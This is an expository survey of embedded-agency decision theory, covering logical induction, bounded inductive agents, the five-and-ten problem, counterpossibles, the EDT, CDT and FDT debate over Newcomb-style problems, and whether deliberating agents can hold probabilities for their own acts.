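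The proof uses a hypothesis that follows the rule where it applies and copies the predictor's forecasts everywhere else, so the two losses can differ only where the rule applies. The predictor's total loss can exceed the hypothesis's by only a fixed amount, so its forecasts cannot keep departing from the rule.

Kusum also proves a form of calibration that holds on every sequence. If the predictor infinitely often gives a bit a probability near 40% of being 1, then close to 40% of those bits are 1s. This restores much of what the agent with the coin lost, but no ordinary program can make these predictions, and the known reflective oracles are at best limit-computable. The results also cover only prediction, not choice.

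### Uncertainty about what follows

An agent can have a true hypothesis and still not know what it implies. Someone who knows the rules of Life and the starting pattern has enough information to determine whether a certain cell will be black after a trillion steps, but may not have time to work it out. Uncertainty about the consequences of what one already believes is called *logical uncertainty*.

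Ordinary probability theory does not allow uncertainty about logical facts. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, use the example of the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, then "1 + 1 = 2" implies it, since in logic any statement implies a true one. The laws of probability require that if A implies B, B is at least as probable as A. So an agent that is certain that 1 + 1 = 2 must also be certain of the digit. Likewise, if the claim is false, the agent must give it probability 0. Someone who has not computed the digit would sensibly give the claim a probability of 10%, but the laws forbid this.

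The usual defence of these laws is that anyone who breaks them will accept a *Dutch book*, a set of bets that is sure to lose. But a bookmaker who has computed the digit can guarantee a win against someone who bets on it at 10%. To be safe from every Dutch book, an agent needs *logical omniscience*, knowledge of every consequence of its beliefs.

Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, prove that no computable function assigns probabilities to the sentences of arithmetic consistently with everything the standard axioms prove. If one did, a program could use it to go through the sentences in order, accepting each one or its negation and always keeping the probability of the accepted set above zero. This would produce a computable, complete and consistent theory of arithmetic, which Gödel's first incompleteness theorem rules out. The best such functions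 are limit-computable, meaning that a program can make a series of guesses that converges to each probability. Mercier and colleagues regard these functions as useless in practice, because nobody can tell how far the current guess is from the final value. Computable probabilities for simpler subjects, such as coin flips, are easy to define, and Huttegger, Walsh and Zaffora Blando (2025), in *Bayesian Convergence for Computably Bounded Agents*, defend them as a model of more realistic Bayesian reasoners.

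One compromise is to start with computable probabilities that are not fully consistent, and to update on each theorem as one proves it. Demski and Garrabrant explain that the probabilities can then swing back and forth forever, as they did for the agent choosing between 0.4 and 0.6. This happens because no computable assignment is consistent with all the theorems, so the prior contains no correct hypothesis.

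### Prices for sentences

Instead of omniscience, *Logical Induction* (2016) requires only that no fast betting strategy can win unlimited money from the agent. Each sentence has a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing otherwise. The agent's probability for the sentence on day n is the price at which it will buy or sell the share that day. Meanwhile, a *deductive process* proves theorems at its own pace and adds them to a list.

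A *trader* is a program that reads the day's prices and places orders. It must run in polynomial time, meaning that its running time on day n is at most some fixed power of n. A trader *exploits* the prices if its possible winnings grow without limit while its possible losses never exceed a fixed amount. Winnings or losses are possible if they would result from some way of marking sentences true or false that fits the theorems on the list so far. A *logical inductor* is a computable sequence of prices that no trader exploits.

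Garrabrant and colleagues show that a logical inductor exists for every deductive process. Their algorithm combines the traders into one "supertrader", adding more of them each day, and looks for prices at which the supertrader has no reason to trade. Such prices exist because a trader's orders must, by definition, vary continuously with prices. A trader that buys a share when its price is low and sells it when its price is high must therefore do neither at some price in between.

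Most of what logical inductors achieve can be proved by showing how a trader could profit if they failed. If the price of a sentence kept moving between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could keep buying at 40 and selling at 60 forever. Logical inductors rule out such a trader, so every price converges instead of swinging endlessly as it does under the obvious compromise. In the limit, the prices also obey the laws of probability.

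Prices can also become accurate before a proof is found. If an efficient program lists one theorem a day, the price of the nth theorem on day n approaches $1, even if the deductive process will not prove it until much later. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who checked enough of Srinivasa Ramanujan's claims to start trusting the ones he could not yet prove. For digits of π that no fast method can predict, the price of "the nth digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents.

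Logical inductors also face a version of the lamp problem. One example is a sentence that is true exactly when its own price on day n is below 50 cents. Over a series of such sentences, the price approaches 50 cents and stays so close that a trader reading it with limited precision cannot tell which side it is on. The agent does no better than chance on these sentences, but they do not spoil its other beliefs.

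The same sentences show that a logical inductor must be slower than the traders it guards against. A trader that could calculate the day's price exactly would buy whenever it was below 50 cents and sell otherwise, making at least 50 cents on each trade. So no polynomial-time algorithm can be a logical inductor. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that their own algorithm is inefficient and that its guarantees hold only in the limit, with poor bounds on how quickly it converges. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) objects that the theory gives no useful estimate of how much computation a given task needs.

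An embedded agent has to act on today's prices, which may be inconsistent and badly wrong. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, suggests that an agent dealing with an unfamiliar program could use logical induction to put a probability on "this program will cooperate" before it finds a proof either way. The agent could then predict the program's behavior but would still need a way to choose its response, and Garrabrant and colleagues say explicitly that a logical inductor is not a method for making decisions.

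### Programs that bid for decisions

In *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) explain that a logical inductor cannot be turned into a decision-maker by having it maximise expected utility, because it would need reliable estimates for acts it is not going to take. They instead judge an agent only by the rewards it receives. In each of an endless series of decisions, the agent picks an option, estimates that option's reward on a scale from 0 to 1, and then learns the reward it received.

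The agent has a list of hypotheses, for example all programs that run within a certain time. For each decision, a hypothesis outputs a recommended option and a promised reward. Oesterheld and colleagues call the agent a *boundedly rational inductive agent* if it meets two conditions:

- **No overestimation.** In the long run, the agent's estimates are on average no higher than its rewards.
- **Coverage.** If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's estimate infinitely often, the agent must have tested it by following its recommendations, and the total shortfall of rewards against promises in those tests must grow without limit.

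Suppose that on day t the agent can take either the 2ᵗ-th binary digit of π, which gives a reward of 0 or 1, or a sure reward of 0.3 on odd days and 0.6 on even days. Assume that it cannot predict the digits. A hypothesis that recommends the sure reward and promises exactly that amount never falls short, so the agent's estimates must eventually be at least as high. A hypothesis that recommends the digit and promises 0.49 yields more than it promises on average, so the estimates must also reach 0.49. The same argument applies to any promise below 0.5. The agent must therefore estimate at least 0.5 on odd days and 0.6 on even days, which averages to 0.55. Since it may not overestimate, it must actually earn that average, which it can do only by taking the digit on nearly all odd days and the sure reward on nearly all even days.

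An algorithm can meet both conditions by auctioning each decision. Every hypothesis has a budget and bids the reward it promises, up to that budget. The agent takes the option that the highest bidder recommends and uses the bid as its estimate. The winning hypothesis pays its bid and receives the reward, so a hypothesis that promises too much runs out of money. A small allowance lets such hypotheses bid again later, but the total allowance per round shrinks towards zero. In round n, for example, the algorithm can give hypothesis i an allowance of 1/(n·i²).

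The required running time is much clearer than for logical induction. If the hypotheses run in time g(t), the auction runs in g(t) times a factor that can grow as slowly as one likes. Except in trivial cases, no agent that covers all these hypotheses can run in time g(t). The guarantees still hold only in the limit.

Oesterheld and colleagues also apply the theory to a choice that works like the lamp. Option A gives a reward of 0.5. Option B gives a reward of 1 if the agent's program chooses A in this decision, and 0 if it chooses B. A logically omniscient agent that always picks the better option would know its own choice in advance. If it knew it would choose A, then B would be worth 1 and it should choose B. If it knew it would choose B, then B would be worth 0 and it should choose A, so no such agent can exist. A boundedly rational inductive agent learns to choose A almost always, because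 B gives no reward whenever the agent chooses it.

This agent does badly by the common standard of *regret*, which compares its rewards with what other options would have given. Each time it chooses A, it misses a supposed reward of 1. An agent could keep its regret low by choosing at random, if the world could not predict the result. Oesterheld and colleagues reject the standard, partly because an agent that minimises regret can end up with lower rewards.

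The theory does tell the agent how to act. If the agent can efficiently identify an option guaranteed to yield at least a certain reward, its long-run average reward will be at least that high. But the agent lacks the consistent beliefs of a logical inductor because it estimates only its own rewards, and Oesterheld and colleagues leave open whether stronger conditions could restore them. The agent is also short-sighted by design, since it learns to maximise the reward of the present decision regardless of the effect on later ones.

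The tests are also a problem for an agent that its world can destroy. Suppose a hypothesis keeps recommending that a robot drive off a cliff and promises a reward of 1. To keep rejecting the hypothesis indefinitely, the robot must repeatedly follow its advice and record a lower reward than promised. The theory allows this because its series of decisions never ends.

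## Valuing actions the agent will not take

An agent can learn the value of some options by trying them, but a robot can't safely learn the value of driving off a cliff that way. It has to estimate what would happen if it took an action it will not take. In a dualistic model, the agent can feed each action into the function that represents the world and compare the results. An embedded agent has no such function. It will perform one action, which is a fact about the world like any other, and the modeller has to define the "value" of the other actions.

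One natural answer is to ask what is likely given that the action happens. For an action A and an outcome B,

$$P(B \mid A) = \frac{P(A \text{ and } B)}{P(A)}$$

If the agent is certain that it will not do A, conditioning on A means dividing zero by zero, which is undefined. Demski and Garrabrant point out that a standard Bayesian agent that knows its own program is in this position with every action but one, because it is logically omniscient and so knows what the program will output. Leaving the undefined actions out of the comparison doesn't help. In an example from *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares 2017), an agent that is certain to take $1 rather than $100 can evaluate only the $1, so it takes the $1.

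Everitt and colleagues avoid the zero by requiring the agent's model to give every action some probability. They also assume that the agent's actual policy is deterministic, so the model is slightly wrong about the agent on purpose. (Where an agent's probabilities for its own acts should come from is a separate problem.)

### The five-and-ten problem

Even when every value is well defined, the values can be absurd. Suppose an agent can take a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill and cares only about money. Both the agent and its universe are short programs, and each can refer to the other's code:

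- The universe, U, outputs 10 if A outputs 10, and 5 if A outputs 5.
- The agent, A, spends a long time looking for a proof of a sentence of the form "if A outputs 5 then U outputs x, and if A outputs 10 then U outputs y", where x and y can be 0, 5 or 10. If it finds a proof with x greater than y, it outputs 5. Otherwise it outputs 10.

If the agent searches long enough for proofs, it takes the five, though one would expect it to find no proof that five is better and so take the ten.

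This happens partly because of how "if" works in logic. "If A outputs 10 then U outputs 0" counts as true whenever A does not output 10, whatever U would have done. The other ingredient is a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955. It applies to proof systems that can reason about their own proofs, such as the standard axioms of arithmetic. With □P for "P is provable", it says

$$\Box(\Box P \rightarrow P) \rightarrow \Box P$$

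By Löb's theorem, if the system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", then it can prove P. So the system can prove that its own proofs of P are reliable only when it can prove P anyway. MIRI's *New report* (2015) quotes Patrick LaVictoire's explanation that the theorem illustrates the basic kind of self-reference that arises when an algorithm treats its own output as part of the universe.

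Now let P be the sentence "if A outputs 5 then U outputs 5, and if A outputs 10 then U outputs 0". The argument has six steps:

1. Suppose P is provable. Then the agent, given enough time, finds a proof with x greater than y and outputs 5.
2. Since A outputs 5, U outputs 5, so the first half of P is true.
3. Since A does not output 10, the second half of P is true as well.
4. So if P is provable, P is true. This reasoning uses only the code of the two programs, so the proof system can carry it out and prove "if P is provable, then P is true".
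5. By Löb's theorem, the system proves P.
6. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

The argument contains no mistake, and P is true. But the agent takes the $5 because it has proved that taking the $10 would yield nothing, and that proof works only because the agent takes the $5. Demski and Garrabrant therefore call the proof *spurious*.

Giving the agent more time to think makes its choice worse, because it is then sure to find the proof that leads it to take the $5. If it gave up early, it would take the $10 by default. Experience doesn't correct the error either, since the agent expects $5, receives $5, and never sees what it would have received by taking the $10.

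The example is somewhat contrived, because the agent outputs 5 when it finds a suitable proof and 10 when it does not. An agent that accepts any proof about what its actions lead to, and tries short proofs first, will take the $10 here, because the straightforward proof is very short. But if U is replaced with a complicated program that behaves the same way, the straightforward proof gets longer while the spurious one barely does, since it doesn't depend on the details of how U works.

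*UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) shows that this more even-handed kind of agent goes wrong only if it knows the order in which it searches for proofs. (UDT, or *updateless decision theory*, is a close relative of the functional decision theory described below.) Once the system can prove that the agent won't take the ten, it can prove any payoff for taking it, so to complete the argument the agent must know that it would find "if I take the ten, I get 0" before "if I take the ten, I get 10".

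### Three repairs and their costs

Yudkowsky and Soares use the *cosmic ray problem* to show that a little uncertainty is not enough to solve this, although people often suggest that it is, since no agent can be sure that its hardware works. An agent can take $1 or $100. Very rarely, a cosmic ray makes it do the opposite of what it would otherwise have done, and it then has to pay $1,000 for a hospital check-up. Suppose the agent believes that it takes the $100 only when a ray has struck. It then expects to lose $900 by taking the $100, so it takes the $1, which makes the belief true. The agent can now divide by the probability of taking the $100, because that probability is no longer zero, but the result leads it to choose the much worse option.

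With *random exploration*, the agent actually takes each action with some small probability and learns from the results. If it faces the five-and-ten problem many times, it will sometimes take the ten, receive $10 and correct its estimate. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* discusses exploration as a fix for a problem with agents that use a logical inductor's prices to estimate the value of their actions. A rich enough trader can push down the estimate for one action. The agent then avoids that action, so the trader loses no money and can do the same thing next time.

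Exploration only works if the agent can't tell when it is about to explore. Otherwise it can treat those occasions as a special case and learn nothing about its ordinary choices. Exploration also shows what happens when the agent does something unpredictably, which may differ from what happens when it does the same thing routinely. Demski and Garrabrant imagine someone applying to be a security guard, whose interviewer is an excellent judge of character. A single random theft might benefit the guard, because the interviewer could not have foreseen it. But someone who concluded from this that stealing is a good policy would not get the job. An agent that explores also has to try its bad options, including the cliff.

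Another repair limits what the agent can prove about itself. Before doing anything else, the agent checks whether it can prove that it will not take some action, and if it can, it takes that action immediately. Benson-Tilsen credits this method, known as *playing chicken with the universe*, to Vladimir Nesov. If the proof system proves only truths, no such proof can exist, because the agent would respond by taking the action and making the proved sentence false. The agent therefore cannot prove that it will not take the ten, which blocks the spurious argument.

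Benson-Tilsen also proves that something like this is unavoidable in a simple model where the agent knows its search order and can ask an oracle whether a given sentence is provable. The agent's choice depends only on the true payoff of each action and the first payoff it tests for each. For example, it takes the five if it first tests 5 for the five and 0 for the ten, but it takes the ten if it first tests 10 for both. Only a search order that starts with the highest possible payoff for every action guarantees the best result whatever the true payoffs are, and this has the same effect as playing chicken.

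The drawback is that the agent deliberately sabotages its own self-knowledge, and Benson-Tilsen notes that the agent might delete the rule if it could edit its code. The rule also doesn't carry over neatly to probabilities. In one framework, taking any zero-probability action may raise its probability only to an infinitesimal.

The modeller can also treat the choice as an intervention from outside. To value taking the ten, the modeller replaces the agent's program in the universe with the number 10, and U outputs 10. Replacing it with 5 gives 5. No proof about the agent can interfere, because the calculation no longer contains the agent. But the modeller has to mark where in the universe the agent's choice goes. Demski and Garrabrant observe that being able to plug different agents into a problem means having already divided the world into an agent and a world with an agent-shaped hole. This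 division brings back the dualistic model. And if the universe runs A in two places, the modeller has to decide whether to replace one copy or both.

### Evidence, causes and computations

Three decision theories answer that question differently. Let A be the agent's act, V the utility of the outcome, and F the output of the agent's decision procedure when it faces this problem. *Evidential decision theory* (EDT) values an act by what one should expect on learning that one has done it:

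$$\text{EDT:}\quad \arg\max_a\; \mathbb{E}[V \mid A=a]$$

*Causal decision theory* (CDT) values an act by what it would bring about:

$$\text{CDT:}\quad \arg\max_a\; \mathbb{E}[V \mid do(A=a)]$$

The *do* operator, which comes from Judea Pearl's work on causation, is the intervention just described. It cuts a variable off from whatever normally determines it, sets its value by hand, and recalculates only what lies downstream. *Functional decision theory* (FDT) values an output of one's decision procedure by what would follow if that procedure gave it wherever it runs:

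$$\text{FDT:}\quad \arg\max_a\; \mathbb{E}[V \mid do(F=a)]$$

The theories agree when an act correlates only with its effects, as in the umbrella example, but disagree when the world contains something that predicts or resembles the agent.

The standard test is *Newcomb's problem*, which Robert Nozick published in 1969. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has already put the million in the opaque box if she predicted that the agent would take only that box, and left it empty otherwise.

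An agent that follows EDT treats its choice as evidence about what the predictor did:

- Take one box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000
- Take both: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000

An agent that follows EDT therefore takes one box. An agent that follows CDT reasons that its choice can't change what is already in the box. If p is the probability that the box is full, one box is worth $1,000,000 × p, and both are worth $1,000 more. The agent therefore takes both boxes and usually leaves with $1,000. An agent that follows FDT reasons that the predictor has worked out what the agent's decision procedure will output, so if the output were different, the prediction would probably have been different too. It calculates the same expected values as the EDT agent and takes one box.

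With these sums, EDT favours one box as soon as the predictor's accuracy exceeds 50.05%. Everitt and colleagues argue that problems with this structure are fairly common, such as when an employer tries to judge whether an employee is trustworthy. They cite a 2009 survey in which 31.4% of philosophers favoured taking both boxes and 21.3% favoured taking one.

EDT and FDT recommend different actions in cases where nothing models the agent. Everitt and colleagues describe a parasite that makes people ill and fond of cats. Half the population has it. Infected people pet a kitten with probability 0.8, and uninfected people with probability 0.2. Petting adds 1 to a person's utility, and having the parasite subtracts 10.

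- EDT: petting is worth 0.8 × (−9) + 0.2 × 1 = −7, and not petting is worth 0.2 × (−10) = −2.
- CDT: petting is worth 0.5 × (−9) + 0.5 × 1 = −4, and not petting is worth 0.5 × (−10) = −5.

An agent that follows EDT leaves the kitten alone, although petting it would do no harm. Yudkowsky and Soares analyse an equivalent problem about smoking, in which FDT agrees with CDT. The parasite does not run the agent's decision procedure, so a different output from that procedure would not change the chance of infection.

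### A prisoner and her twin

The predictor can seem like a trick, but a copy of the agent raises the same question. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, an agent and her psychological twin sit in separate rooms and each choose to cooperate or defect. The agent's payoffs are:

| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| Agent defects | 5 | 1 |

Suppose the twin's act matches the agent's with probability r, whichever act the agent chooses. By EDT, the two acts are worth

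$$\text{cooperate: } 3r \qquad\qquad \text{defect: } r + 5(1-r) = 5-4r$$

Cooperating is better when 7r is greater than 5, so the agent cooperates if r exceeds 5/7, or about 71%.

CDT assumes that the agent's act does not affect the twin's choice. If the twin cooperates with probability p, cooperating is worth 3p and defecting is worth 5p + (1 − p) = 1 + 4p. Defecting is better by 1 + p, so the agent always defects, however similar the twins are. Two exact copies get 1 each if they follow CDT and 3 each if they follow EDT.

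Under FDT, the answer depends on why the twins match. If they run the same procedure without error, the output "cooperate" leads to 3 and "defect" leads to 1, so the agent cooperates. If they run the same procedure but the twin does the opposite by mistake 10% of the time, cooperating is worth 2.7 and defecting 1.4, so it still cooperates. But if they match 90% of the time for a reason unrelated to how they decide, like the parasite, the agent's output makes no difference to the twin and the agent defects, whereas EDT still favours cooperating.

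Twins who merely think alike fall between those extremes. Demski and Garrabrant suggest that an agent's "logical control" over another should decrease as the two become less alike, but leave open how this would work.

### If a fixed computation came out differently

Using FDT requires working out what would follow if the agent's decision procedure gave a different output. A program's output on a given input is a mathematical fact, so if the procedure outputs "one box", supposing that it outputs "both" is like supposing that 6288 + 1048 is not 7336. Philosophers call a conditional with an impossible premise like this a *counterpossible*.

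Ordinary logic doesn't help here, because anything follows from a contradiction. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, in a passage quoted in *Contaminated Worlds Theory*, concludes that FDT is doomed if such suppositions work this way. On that reading, if the procedure had output "both", the opaque box would have been both full and empty. The proof-searching agent had the same problem in the five-and-ten problem when it used a logical "if" to evaluate an action it was not going to take.

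Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that they can't define an operator that takes a false mathematical statement and returns a sensible probability distribution. Instead, they require someone to supply a diagram that shows which parts of the world depend on the procedure's output. Researchers have methods for finding causal diagrams from experiments, but nobody has a method for finding this kind of diagram. Yudkowsky and Soares call this perhaps the largest open problem for their theory, and *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) also calls it the largest.

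If 6288 + 1048 had equalled 7337, every calculator computing that sum would have shown 7337. It is unclear whether a calculator computing 6288 + 1049 would then have shown 7338 or still 7337, and no experiment could settle this. The same question arises when a predictor runs a program that is almost identical to the agent's.

Kocurek argues in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents* that the problem is narrower than it looks. An agent can suppose that its decision procedure, whichever it is, had output something else. That could have been true, because the agent might have had a different procedure. Most people don't know what procedure they use, so they can reason this way, and doing so arguably still gives FDT's answers in the standard cases. It fails for an agent that is certain which procedure it runs and would stay certain under the supposition, as a program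 that can read its own source code might.

For that agent, Kocurek describes several accounts of counterpossibles. Some add impossible worlds, some put mathematical facts into causal diagrams, and some, including Kocurek's own, treat the supposition as a shift in what the words mean. The reinterpretation account can also keep the agent's probabilities consistent, but it leaves open which reinterpretations are reasonable, the same question as in the calculator case.

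### Choosing more than once

Everitt and colleagues extend EDT and CDT to an agent that acts, receives a percept and acts again, up to a fixed last step. As with the parasite, a hidden state can influence both percepts and actions. EDT splits into two theories, depending on what the agent counts as evidence about the next percept:

- *Action-evidential*: the history so far and the next action.
- *Policy-evidential*: the history so far, the next action, and everything the agent's policy would do afterwards.

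Everitt and colleagues prove that intervening on the whole policy gives the same prediction for the next percept as intervening on the next action alone, so CDT has only one extension. The predictions match because an intervention cuts the action off from its causes, which means later actions provide no evidence about the hidden state.

The two evidential theories lead to different choices in a longer version of the parasite problem. The agent can first see a doctor, who removes the parasite, but it loses 4 by going. If it does not go, it meets a kitten with probability 0.2 if infected and with certainty if healthy. Under either version of EDT, the agent will not pet the kitten. The action-evidential agent values staying away from the doctor at about −4.3, so it goes. The policy-evidential agent also takes its own disposition not to pet a kitten as evidence that it is healthy, so it values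 staying away at about −3.5 and does not go.

The numbers depend on an odd detail of the model. An infected agent that meets no kitten still makes a second choice, which has no effect, and the model gives each option probability one half. The policy specifies this choice too, which halves the weight of the histories in which the agent is ill and meets no kitten. Without this choice, the policy-evidential value of staying away would be about −5.1, and both agents would see the doctor. The two definitions differ, but the example does not show that thinking about one's whole policy is generally reassuring.

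In one longer version of Newcomb's problem, the agent can pay $300,000, before the prediction, for a contract that fines it $2,000 if it takes both boxes. A CDT agent that initially gives the opaque box an even chance of being full buys the contract, because it expects $700,000 with it and $501,000 without it. In another version, the agent may look into the opaque box before choosing. The action-evidential and policy-evidential agents both refuse, because after looking they would take both boxes whatever they saw. Both expect $990,000 if they don't look. If they look, the action-evidential agent expects $501,000, but the policy-evidential agent expects only $11,000, because it counts its plan to take both boxes as evidence that the opaque box is empty.

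Everitt and colleagues judge the theories by which agent ends up with the most utility. By that test, CDT loses in the Newcomb problems and EDT loses in the parasite problems, so they accept neither as the final answer. They add that neither theory is fully embedded, because neither can represent the logical link between two copies of the same program.

### What each camp says

Supporters of CDT reply that the twin's act is already fixed, or at least beyond the agent's influence. Defecting pays more whatever the twin does, and a friend who could see the twin's choice would advise the agent to defect in either case. Agents who cooperate with their copies do end up richer, but on this view they were lucky to have cooperative copies. James Joyce, a leading defender of CDT, similarly holds that Newcomb's predictor rewards irrationality.

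Yudkowsky and Soares answer that the predictor responds only to what an agent decides, so an agent can get the million by predictably taking one box, whatever its reason. They call a problem *fair* if the outcome depends only on the agent's behaviour in it, and they know of no fair problem in which FDT loses to a rival. But they admit that they cannot yet define fairness precisely. For instance, a game could punish anyone who acts like a copy of one particular FDT agent. Its outcome would depend only on behaviour, but that agent would always lose.

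The two sides use different measures of success. Defecting always scores higher if we change one player's act and hold the twin's fixed. But if we change the decision theory that both twins follow, EDT and FDT score 3 and CDT scores 1. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, complains that writers on both sides often say one theory does better without stating a measure, and proposes judging a theory by what would happen if a whole population had to follow it. This clarifies the disagreement but doesn't resolve it, because a supporter of CDT can deny that the best theory for a population to follow is the best guide for one agent whose twin has already chosen.

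CDT also has trouble with impossible suppositions. When an agent that took both boxes asks what would have happened if it had taken one, it imagines a predictor known to be perfect making a mistake. A later critique with the same main title, *Functional Decision Theory*, replies that CDT holds fixed only which things depend causally on the act, so a CDT agent need not imagine performing one act in a world whose starting conditions determine another.

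Schwarz, in *Fixing the Past and the Laws (EDC, ch.5)*, describes a case from the philosopher Arif Ahmed, a defender of EDT, that tests this reply. A woman is confident that certain deterministic laws are true. She strongly wants those laws, together with the state of the world 10,000 years ago, to imply that she will now lower her hand. She also wants, less strongly, to raise it. If she treats the distant past as fixed, she should raise her hand, although she is sure that doing so means the past was not as she hoped. If she lets the past vary with her choice, she gives up the reason for defecting against the twin.

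Defenders of EDT can say that their theory needs only probabilities, not a diagram of causes or computations. If an act is more likely in some hidden states than in others, performing it is evidence about the hidden state, and it seems strange for a rational agent to ignore evidence. They answer the kitten problem with the *tickle defence*. Someone infected would already feel an unusual urge to pet the kitten. Once the agent has noticed the urge, petting the kitten is no further evidence of the parasite, so the agent can pet it. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this defence for the smoking version and recommend that philosophers abandon that example.

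A harder case for evidential decision theory (EDT) involves a homeowner who hears a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and perfect predictor sends her a letter only if exactly one of these is true: there are no termites and she will respond by paying $1,000, or there are termites and she will not pay. Once she has the letter, paying would prove that there are no termites, so EDT recommends paying. But someone who always refuses has termites just as often as someone who pays, and keeps the $1,000. The tickle defence doesn't help, because even if she knows everything about her own motives, the letter still links her payment to the termites.

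FDT's supporters point out that an agent following it takes one box, cooperates with exact copies of itself, pets the kitten and ignores the letter. The theory's most awkward verdict comes when both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent and the predictor fills the large one only if she expects the agent to leave the $1,000 behind on seeing it full. When the agent sees the million, CDT and EDT both recommend taking everything. FDT recommends leaving the $1,000, because a procedure that outputs "one box" on seeing a full box has an expected payoff of about $990,000, compared with about $11,000 for one that outputs "both". Kocurek, who supports CDT, objects that the agent gives up money it could take. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that 99 out of 100 agents inclined to take both would be looking at an empty box.

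## Predicting a choice while making it

An agent that models the whole world has to model its own next act. In *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, Hájek describes a diner choosing between red and white wine. A waiter who knows her habits might give red a probability of 70%. Philosophers disagree about whether the diner can have such a probability herself while she is deciding. If she can't, no agent can have a complete probabilistic model of a world that contains it, because the model will lack probabilities for whatever the agent is deciding to do.

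If people had no probabilities for their own choices while deliberating, they would also lack probabilities for some other facts. Hájek imagines choosing between a holiday in Italy and one in Iraq, knowing that his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq. Any probability he gave to her worrying would also be his probability of choosing Iraq, so he could have neither.

### The argument from betting

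Levi (2007) argues against such probabilities in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, defending the slogan "deliberation crowds out prediction". Wolfgang Spohn argued for much the same view in 1977. Both start from the usual measure of a probability, the price at which someone would either buy or sell a bet, as with the shares in logical induction.

Spohn argued that bets cannot measure an agent's probabilities for her own acts, because she cares only about the net gain from the bet. Rabinowicz, in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, illustrates this with an agent who prefers act B to act A but would do A for a bonus of more than 4. One ticket costs 10 and pays 15 if she does A, a net gain of 5, so she buys it and does A. Another costs 4 and pays 6 if she does A, a net gain of only 2, so she refuses it and does B. Each ticket costs two thirds of its prize, so she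 would treat them alike if her bets reflected a fixed probability for A.

Levi treats the act and the bet as a single choice. Suppose red wine is worth 6 to the diner and white is worth 5, and a ticket pays 10 if she orders red. Even if the ticket costs 10, buying it and ordering red is worth 6 + 10 − 10 = 6, so she loses nothing. Her betting price then implies that she is certain to order red. Levi also holds that an act one is certain not to perform is no longer an option. White wine would therefore not be an option, and a theory of rational choice would never have anything to rule out. To avoid this result, he denies that a deliberating agent should have probabilities for its options, at least of the kind used to calculate expected values. He allows that it could have other kinds, but considers them useless for deciding.

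Rabinowicz replies that the diner's willingness to buy the ticket and order red does not show that she would buy the ticket on its own. A driver behind a slow vehicle may be willing to change lanes and accelerate, but he won't accelerate if he doubts that he will change lanes. Levi answers that when an agent considers a bet on its own, she is not deliberating about the act.

A better reply is that the bet interferes with the probability it is supposed to measure. Hájek is highly confident that he will fall asleep tonight, but he would be much less confident if someone promised him a million dollars for doing so, because the prize might keep him awake. A bet on one's own choice interferes in the same way. The betting argument therefore shows that bets can't measure an agent's probabilities for its options, but not that the agent has no such probabilities.

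The argument does succeed against a theory that defines probabilities by bets. Liu and Price (2019), in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, show that Frank Ramsey's theory cannot assign a probability to one's present act, because a bet on the act adds a reward for doing it. But they also point out that such a theory is easy to extend. The agent could carry a phone that forecasts the agent's choices from past purchases and restaurant bookings, and the extended theory could use those forecasts wherever the agent has no probability of its own.

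Levi's other premises are also doubtful. The diner may be certain that she will choose the better wine and still deliberate to find out which one that is. Being certain that she won't choose an option doesn't remove it either. As Hájek says, she can be sure that she won't order a shot of petrol and still be able to order one.

### Are these probabilities any use?

Spohn also argued that act probabilities play no part in deciding, since an agent chooses the act it likes best, however likely that act is. James Joyce rejects the slogan but accepts part of this argument. Liu and Price quote his view that it is always a fallacy to reason "I am likely to do this, so I should".

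Rabinowicz notes that an agent could have a probability for an outcome given an act without having one for the act itself, so EDT may not need act probabilities even though it conditions on the act. Levi likewise accepts versions of expected utility theory that use the probabilities of consequences given each option but no probabilities for the options themselves.

An agent that knows enough about a predictor will have act probabilities anyway. In Newcomb's problem, let *a* be the agent's probability of taking one box, and *b* its probability that the predictor foresaw one box. Suppose the agent thinks that each act has a 90% chance of matching the prediction, and that each prediction has a 90% chance of coming true. Two equations of the kind Rabinowicz gives then fix both numbers:

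$$a = 0.9b + 0.1(1-b), \qquad b = 0.9a + 0.1(1-a)$$

The only solution is *a* = *b* = ½. So the agent can't consistently hold these beliefs about the predictor while refusing to give its own act a probability. Levi accepts the connection and concludes that such cases are not proper decision problems. This protects his thesis but has a serious drawback, because it rules out a case that other philosophers have been trying to solve since 1969. Arif Ahmed also criticizes the thesis.

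### Deciding and forecasting

Joyce holds that an agent's beliefs about its decision are part of making it. In the account that Liu and Price quote, the diner becomes more confident that she will decide on red as red comes to look better, and she has decided once she is certain. Her belief is self-fulfilling, so becoming more confident also gives her evidence that she is right. She can therefore set aside older evidence, such as having ordered white on her last ten visits. This freedom covers only the choice she is making now, not what she will order next week. Joyce concludes in *Are Newcomb problems really decisions?* that Newcomb's problem remains a counterexample to EDT once we recognise this freedom.

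The philosopher Jenann Ismael has a similar view, saying in a passage quoted by Liu and Price that our knowledge of our own intentions is genuine but "degenerate because self-fulfilling". She also thinks the past seems fixed and the future open because we feel that we can affect only the future. In *The practical arrow*, Price thinks this explanation is incomplete, and he distinguishes more sharply than Ismael between an agent and a mere observer, even one that represents itself. For example, a weather computer that allowed for the heat of its own processors would represent itself but would not decide anything.

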